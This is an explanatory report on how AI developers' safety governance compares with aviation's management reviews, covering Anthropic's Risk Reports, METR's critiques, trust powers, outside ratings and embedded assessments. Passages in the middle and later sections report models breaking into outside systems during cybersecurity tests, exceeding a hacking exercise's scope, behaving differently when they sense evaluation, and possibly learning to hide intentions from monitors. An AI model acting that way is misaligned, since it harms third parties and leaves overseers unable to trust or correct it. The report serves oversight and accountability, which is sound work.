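Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report describes the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, the longest gap the policy allows. It is 186 pages long, which is a lot for a part-time trustee to read.

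A Risk Report must cover every model that Anthropic has released and any unreleased model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focused its misalignment section on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company called Model 2.

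The policy lists four dangers to assess: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic must present its evidence, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the residual risk. It must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

In the report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described, and any safety goals it missed. If it started using a risky new model internally between reports, it must reconsider whether that decision still looks reasonable. These requirements are the part of the policy that most resembles a management review, because the company compares what it did with what it said it would do.

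In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that should block requests for help with weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It therefore revised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Directors and trustees who relied on the February report had probably trusted a safeguard that was partly missing.

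In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other lapses in the August report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide them.

A Risk Report goes through these steps:

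1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees criticise it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with this feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models.
4. They promptly send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust.
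5. Anthropic publishes a version with some passages removed. At least 200 employees can read the full text.

Sending the feedback upward is a good idea because it lets directors see which objections the executives overruled. Boeing's directors, by comparison, mostly saw what managers chose to put in their presentations.

Besides approving reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees whether safety work has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. These duties let the officer act quickly on a report's findings, but they also mean the officer is judging the results of their own decisions. Employees can complain about a breach of the policy to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must receive it.

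Release decisions follow a separate schedule. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, but it must publish a shorter analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If the company recognises that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks, it must produce such an analysis within 30 days.

### When the board, the Trust or outsiders must get involved

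The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve a Risk Report alone if what the policy calls a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report as well. In such an analysis, Anthropic might conclude that its new model could help terrorists make a weapon, but argue that releasing it would add little danger because a competitor's model could already do the same.

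A second opinion is sensible here because executives under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive, and every developer can make it about the others. But the executives write the report, so they are the first to judge whether the argument plays a "major" role.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

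Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust a larger part. On the policy's web page, Anthropic (2026) lists the additions:

- The company must brief the trustees regularly. The briefings cover model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses.
- The trustees can request an external review of a Risk Report, or of sections of it, even when the policy does not otherwise require one.
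- The company needs the trustees' approval for its choice of external reviewers.

These powers are the Trust's most useful for reviewing safety, because they let trustees get evidence from people who don't work for Amodei. But they are less secure than the power to elect directors, because the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, without its consent. If the board took these powers away, the trustees could respond by replacing most of the directors.

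Timing also limits what an external review can do. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The executives have already approved the report by then, and the directors may have finished discussing it. Anthropic says that it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

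### Checks on the safety system itself

Risk Reports mainly assess the risks from Anthropic's models, but the policy also requires checks on whether the company follows its own rules. Anthropic must "regularly" review internally how it is implementing the policy, though the policy does not specify an interval, an agenda or who must receive the results. About once a year, the company must also commission outsiders to check whether it followed the main procedures. Their review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could confirm that Anthropic described its classifiers on time without assessing whether the classifiers worked.

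Directors get a quarterly update on reports that staff may have broken the policy. Anthropic must tell the directors promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk.

The clearest public example of Anthropic reviewing its system is from October 2024, when it looked back on the policy's first year. It found that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. More seriously, some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it make several attempts. Such tests can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and began systematically tracking the gaps in its testing.

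It also extended the deadline from three months to six, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than well. The change may have been right, but an organisation that relaxes a rule after breaking it needs to check later whether the promised benefit appeared, in this case whether the tests improved. Otherwise its standards can drift, like the airline's alert lines that reset to match last year's performance.

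Version 3.0 added something closer to an airline's safety objectives, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that Anthropic shares with the board and the Trust. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met two of the goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first of these with more detailed goals. The goals are not binding, but anyone can ask why the company missed one.

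### What version 3.0 took away

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is that a careful company that stopped alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept some conditional promises, such as delaying work as needed if it clearly had a highly capable model before anyone else, until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may also pause in other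 circumstances.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed the change among reasons to doubt the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Amodei, who, in Mowshowitz's summary, defended the new policy by saying that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, such as its strict biological safeguards and its support for California's SB 53. He argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible.

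The change fairly clearly weakens safety review, though both sides have a point about the industry. Under the old promise, a reviewer who found an inadequate safeguard could say that the company had to stop. Now the people running the business weigh that finding when they judge whether the benefits justify the risks. However, the new Risk Reports give outsiders much more to criticise than the promise did.

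### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR, a non-profit research group that tests frontier models, criticised the August report. Its first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

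Anthropic had supported this rating with eight main claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, given its tests and its experience with earlier models, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

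METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

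This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Its feedback led only to small changes in wording and method and did not affect the conclusions.

### What a board relying on the report would have missed

A director who read only that the risk was "low" would not have known whether that judgment relied more on alignment training or on the models' limited ability to do much harm in secret. Risk kept low by alignment training may stay low as models improve, but an argument based on limited ability will weaken with each new generation. A board that understood this would want to decide in advance which new ability would make it reconsider, and to pay for better monitoring before any model had that ability.

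The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters even more. BP's leaders trusted injury rates that could not have warned them of an explosion, and Anthropic's directors could make a similar mistake if its tests would produce a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low.

The directors and trustees should have received the full Risk Report, so they may well have read the withheld examples. But they did not have METR's interpretation of those examples until long after the executives had approved the report. METR published its review 67 days after Anthropic published the report.

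METR had made a similar criticism before in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that a different section of the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. At an airline, inspectors treat repeated audit findings as a warning about the whole system. Anthropic's board could reasonably ask why outside reviewers twice found that the company's arguments did not adequately support its conclusions.

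A third review covered the August report's section on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of that section. The public version said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

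A doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of the test for a highly capable model, and that label can make outside review compulsory, so small differences around a factor of two matter. Anthropic had revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. It explained that the threshold should capture the start of a dramatic acceleration and had proved hard to define. Directors should still be wary when a company adjusts a threshold just as its models approach it, although Anthropic's explanation is plausible and METR reviewed the section anyway.

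Directors who read the private version would have seen these doubts, but the public could not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement.

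### Anthropic's offer of more access

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal systems with nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave them company computers and office space, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. This arrangement addresses two weaknesses of the misalignment review, which had narrower access and could be published only with Anthropic's permission.

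Some critics think METR is the wrong choice. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

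Anthropic's policy partly addresses the last objection by barring individual reviewers under the compulsory process from having a financial interest in Anthropic, or relatives, partners or housemates who work there. METR's willingness to call a report inadequate is also some evidence of independence. But Gyges is right that a reviewer who is there by invitation can lose access, whereas bank supervisors, whom Amodei gave as a precedent, have legal authority.

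### Did the cybersecurity incidents lead to a review at the top?

Anthropic's most serious known failures of 2026 also happened during tests. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment.

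Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude examined the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. They found no other cases as bad. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so the February Risk Report could not have warned directors about it.

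In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. A letter to Congress, which the company later walked back, attributed them to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models.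 Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

Anthropic's executives responded by changing the company's security practices, investigating what the models had done and planning an independent review by METR. It is unclear whether the board or the Trust held its own review. The policy does not require either body to publish its discussions, so one could have taken place in private.

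The policy gives both bodies ways to hear about such failures. The trustees' regular briefings cover tests and safeguards, and the directors should hear promptly if the company confirms that a breach of the policy created a material safety risk. It is less clear whether a partner's mistake would count as a breach by Anthropic. The company disclosed all five cases after 15 July, so the August report did not have to cover them fully. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will have to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the last one.

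Directors who did review the incidents should have asked why nobody noticed the January case when it happened, who was responsible for checking the partner's test environment, and what Anthropic did after it first saw the models behave this way. If Anthropic already knew about both tendencies and still ran powerful models without confirming that they were offline, the weakness lay in how the company acts on its own findings, and a better firewall would fix only part of the problem.

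### How much power does the Trust really have?

The longest-running criticism is that outsiders cannot read the agreement that governs the Trust. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, argued in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. That is reasonable for a new institution, but outsiders need to know how large the supermajority must be.

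In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's then-current certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. Any override must therefore have been in the unpublished trust agreement.

According to the securities filing, the founders now control most votes on general matters, so public investors cannot outvote them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will control the company only after enough founders have left. If so, the trustees are well protected from impatient investors but much less protected from the people who run Anthropic, including the chief executive, who approves the Risk Reports. The founders would still need the employees' support, which is a real obstacle,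 particularly if many employees joined because of the company's stance on safety.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) similarly found that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its mission. Pressure to make a profit may test Anthropic's commitment to that mission more now that it has public shareholders, even if they cannot remove its leaders.

The trustees may have wanted time to find a good candidate, but while the board seat was vacant, the chief executive had the casting vote on a board that they were entitled to control.

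Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its publicly known actions are mostly appointments, and some trustees are better known for economics, law or diplomacy than for work on AI. Defenders can reply that choosing directors requires sound judgement about people and institutions, and that trustees can ask external reviewers for technical advice. The trustees may also have influenced decisions privately, or may have seen little reason to intervene because they were satisfied with the company.

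The Trust could help outsiders judge this without revealing secrets about the models. Once a year, it could publish how many external reviews it requested, whether it rejected any proposed reviewers, and how soon the company told it about each serious incident.

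## Which parts of aviation's review do AI developers have, and which do they lack?

Google DeepMind has published less than OpenAI or Anthropic about who reviews safety. It is part of Google, which Alphabet owns, so people outside the laboratory may make some of its most important safety decisions.

### Google DeepMind's arrangements

Google sets out its rules in the *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and a lower tier for significant but less severe harm. Staff normally test a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside the company. If the model has reached a critical level, they write a safety case.

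Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify who decides whether to accept the safety case. Its three-sentence governance section describes responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but names no officer, committee or board. Version 2.0, from February 2025, did name the company's AGI Safety Council as the body that would periodically review its implementation. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

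Google's update on its responsible AI work (Google, 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. The council could hold a good management review because it includes both people who control budgets and directors who supervise them. But it is unclear how often the council meets, what it has to examine, or whether it can stop a release.

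Google is clearer about its yearly review. At least once a year, the company assesses whether the framework is appropriate and whether staff have followed it. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds for serious doubt about either. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the assessment and the updated framework. Google doesn't name these bodies, but they should see more than OpenAI's SSC, which OpenAI promises to show only material updates.

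### The comparison, element by element

"Documented" means that public rules or company documents describe the element, and "partly documented" means they describe only part of it. "Not public" means outsiders cannot tell whether the company has the element, so a company may well do more than its marks show. The aviation column covers rules and official guidance, not what individual airlines do.

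| Element | Aviation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named accountable person | Documented: the accountable executive | Partly documented: the chief executive accepts residual risk but has no set part in the yearly framework assessment | Documented: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report | Not public |
| Fixed interval | Partly documented: "regularly" under the FAA's rule; at least yearly for airlines in IOSA | Documented: at least every 12 months | Documented: a Risk Report every three to six months | Documented: at least once a year |
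| Required inputs | Documented: safety performance, for the FAA's five purposes | Partly documented: adequacy of the framework and, for the EU, lapses | Documented: how well safeguards work, departures from the last report, missed goals | Partly documented: record of adherence, research and test results, "as necessary" |
| Decisions on resources | Documented: a task of the safety review board | Partly documented: the chief executive is responsible for resourcing the Preparedness Framework | Partly documented: the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees resources | Not public |
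| Tracked follow-up | Documented: the safety review board monitors whether actions are on time | Partly documented: remediation plans for lapses under the EU Code | Partly documented: the next Risk Report covers departures and missed goals | Not public |
| Independent internal audit | Documented | Partly documented: compliance reviews and security audits | Partly documented: outsiders check procedures about once a year | Not public: compliance reviews, but nothing about their independence |
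| Independence of the reviewers | Partly documented: auditors are independent, but the accountable executive is not | Documented: the chief executive is not on the SSC | Documented: trustees have no financial stake | Partly documented: the council includes Alphabet directors |
| Inspection by a regulator | Documented | Partly documented: the EU can demand information, but no routine inspections | Partly documented: as for OpenAI | Partly documented: as for OpenAI |

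The AI developers do best on having a fixed review interval and independent reviewers, the two elements where aviation's written requirements are weakest. None of the three developers fully documents tracked follow-up, internal audit, inspection or decisions on resources. A company needs all four to turn a review into changes and to find out whether the changes worked.

### Independent reviewers who don't control the budget

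On paper, the people who lead safety oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic are more independent than an airline's accountable executive, who reviews a system they also run. This is an advantage because if the security budget had been cut, for example, an SSC member would not have made the cut and would have less reason to avoid discussing it.

But that member cannot hire a security engineer either, and mostly learns about a shortage from the executives who caused it. In aviation, executives conduct their own review below the level of board oversight. The AI developers have documented their oversight bodies much better than the executive review that should come first. Anthropic comes closest to having both, because its chief executive must respond to each Risk Report before the board and the Trust usually see it.

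The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. At an airline, by contrast, the safety manager advises, and the accountable executive decides and answers for the result. This arrangement works better when someone outside the company can examine the decision afterwards, as an FAA inspector can. OpenAI could keep the override but require its chief executive to send the board's Safety and Security Committee the reasons for each override within a day.

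### Releases and documents, or controls and fixes?

Most of what AI developers publish about safety oversight concerns a release or a document. Outsiders can read test results for a new model, compare two versions of a framework, and learn that the SSC twice formally asked for a delay. But they can rarely find out whether a safeguard worked over the past year or whether staff finished the fixes leaders ordered.

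Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial exception, since they must describe how well safeguards work. OpenAI's retrospectives, which deal with open action items after an incident, are optional. Google may change its risk thresholds or tests after a yearly review, but its framework does not require anyone to check on the changes ordered the year before.

Airlines don't publish the minutes of their reviews either, so travellers can't tell whether an airline closed its overdue safety actions. But the FAA can ask for the records, so it matters less when an airline doesn't publish its minutes than when an AI developer doesn't.

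### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta has published a more detailed safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute still advises the company to set up a way of auditing it. The institute also thinks Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable as written but undermined by how the company has treated dissent. Microsoft said in its February 2025 framework that its arrangements were subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, which is more than most developers have promised. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, now part of SpaceX, and no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about release.

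### How outsiders grade the developers

The most detailed rating of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could reach 52% without devising any new practices if it adopted the best existing practice among the 12 on each criterion.

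In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These scores are based on documents, several of which have since changed. A company could therefore raise its score by writing a better framework, even if it didn't follow it.

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks, assessing nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts each graded the companies from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

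| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D |

Microsoft is not in the index. Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate, so the grade does not measure management review. Whistleblowing greatly affects what leaders hear, but a company could earn a B without its executives ever having reviewed the safety system as a whole. "Risk governance" is a separate indicator under safety frameworks.

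The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the public learned of that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also campaigns for stricter AI regulation, so it is not neutral, although the panel members decided the grades themselves. The two ratings broadly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead and that even they have serious gaps. But both ratings rely on much of the same public evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two separate inspections would be.

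### Does aviation's model fit AI?

Airlines review safety in response to events as well as on a schedule. They assess risks when they change their operations, investigate incidents, and redesign a control as soon as they find that it has failed. The EU Code and AI developers' own frameworks have similar triggers. Yearly reviews alone could be too slow for AI developers. An airliner may stay in service for 25 years, but a developer may release several models between yearly reviews, and the model that caused a problem may already be gone by the time leaders meet.

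OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a review of this kind. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access. This response was sensible and much faster than one that waited for a yearly meeting.

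OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A review after one failure may miss a related weakness elsewhere in the company, and the regular review is partly meant to find what several failures have in common. Faster change makes the regular review more important, although leaders should probably hold it every quarter instead of every year.

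Another objection is that there is almost no data on severe AI harms. Airlines have a similar problem, so they track precursors such as unstable approaches. AI developers have plenty of possible precursors to track, since computers can record almost everything an AI agent does.

Nobody knows which minor AI incidents tend to come before a catastrophe, because nobody has investigated an AI catastrophe in the way that investigators have traced many runway accidents back to unstable approaches. Models can also behave differently under test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects their behaviour. If a new model tries to escape its test environment half as often as the old one, it may be safer or better at recognising a test.

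This objection is partly right, so AI leaders should put less weight on incident rates and more on drills of their safeguards. For example, staff could plant 200 simulated dangerous actions in the logs, without telling the monitoring team when, and report how many the team caught. A model's good behaviour under test would not distort that figure much, though real dangerous actions may be harder to spot than simulated ones.

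The objection about inspection is harder to answer. For decades, airlines have been visited by officials who can read their records and question their pilots. If AI developers copy the agenda without the inspectors, they could easily end up with the ritual reviews found in some ISO-certified companies. Boeing and BP's Texas City refinery both had regulators, so inspection is not enough by itself. That is a reason to want a good internal review as well, but it doesn't show that a review works without inspection.

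Congress is considering ways to fill this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so for now any outside check on the executives' reviews will depend largely on what companies agree to.

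### An internal audit function

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes that AI developers adopt the "three lines of defence" that many banks use. The first line is the research and product teams, which are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and monitor those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board. The EU Code divides responsibilities in much the same way.

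Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) concentrates on internal auditors, who would be independent of senior managers and would tell directors whether the company's risk management was adequate and effective. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

Auditors at the fictional developer could have given the board one page listing the shorter testing times, the escapes and the unfilled security posts that the yearly assessment left out. They would have needed only access to the records and permission to send the page without the vice president for safety rewriting it, and they would not have had to decide how dangerous the models were.

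Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be the worst in AI. An auditor trained in finance can confirm that a test took place but may not notice that the testers gave the model only one attempt. Auditors would therefore need their own technical staff, but people with those skills are in great demand in the teams they would audit.

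### Linking risks to safeguards with numbers

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's proposal, which includes a named owner for each risk, board oversight of senior managers, and an independent audit function. Its most distinctive part is a pair of measurements. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous a model might be, for instance through its score on certain tasks, and a key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works, for instance how often containment succeeds. The company first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then works out how well its safeguards must work at each level of danger.

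Suppose a developer runs 10,000 risky tests a year and will tolerate an average of one uncontained escape. Its current model tries to escape in 1% of tests, or 100 times, so containment has to succeed 99% of the time. The next model tries in 5% of tests, or 500 times, so containment has to succeed 99.8% of the time. If drills show that containment still succeeds only 99% of the time, the company should expect five escapes a year.

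Leaders could then pay for better containment, cut the number of tests to 2,000, or stop. Under SaferAI's framework, a company that can't reach the required level of control must pause development. Knowing what has changed and what each option would achieve is much more useful to an executive than a statement that safeguards are "appropriate".

The calculation depends on estimates that may be badly wrong, especially for harms that have never happened. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts to estimate some of the steps. For comparison, they note that the FAA wants catastrophic failures of an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can support such a figure with component tests and decades of service data, and AI developers have nothing similar. With numbers, a board could still see disagreements that vague words hide, but it should ask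 for the range of estimates as well as the average.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI began the first phase of its embedded assessments, in which people from outside research groups work with some of its internal systems. The four groups have different tasks:

| Group | What it examines | What leaders could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, in training, tests and internal use | Whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
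| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Possible safety improvements, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | The company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Whether those tests measure what they should |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce's staff can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. These terms address one of the SSC's main weaknesses, its dependence on what executives choose to tell it.

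The public will get less information. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as those that carried out the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both groups can still explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

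In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

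The assessments are also limited by their short duration. Apollo's six people have four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An assessor who stays can check whether a repair made in January still works in June. Apollo and Transluce have not announced any plan to check whether OpenAI finished the repairs it ordered after the July attack, so OpenAI's executives are still responsible for checking.

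### The White House deadlines

Other developers may soon have outside auditors too. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the government's task force set deadlines for meeting it. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), the companies must set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each must write standards for its internal controls and form an independent committee to review its compliance with the agreement.

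The agreement is not legally binding, and the signatories have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The committees' task is also narrower than a management review. A committee could report full compliance once its company had hired an auditor and written the standards, without asking what the auditor had found. The committees would be more useful if the auditors reported to them directly, and if executives had to tell them each quarter which findings were still open and what fixing them would cost.
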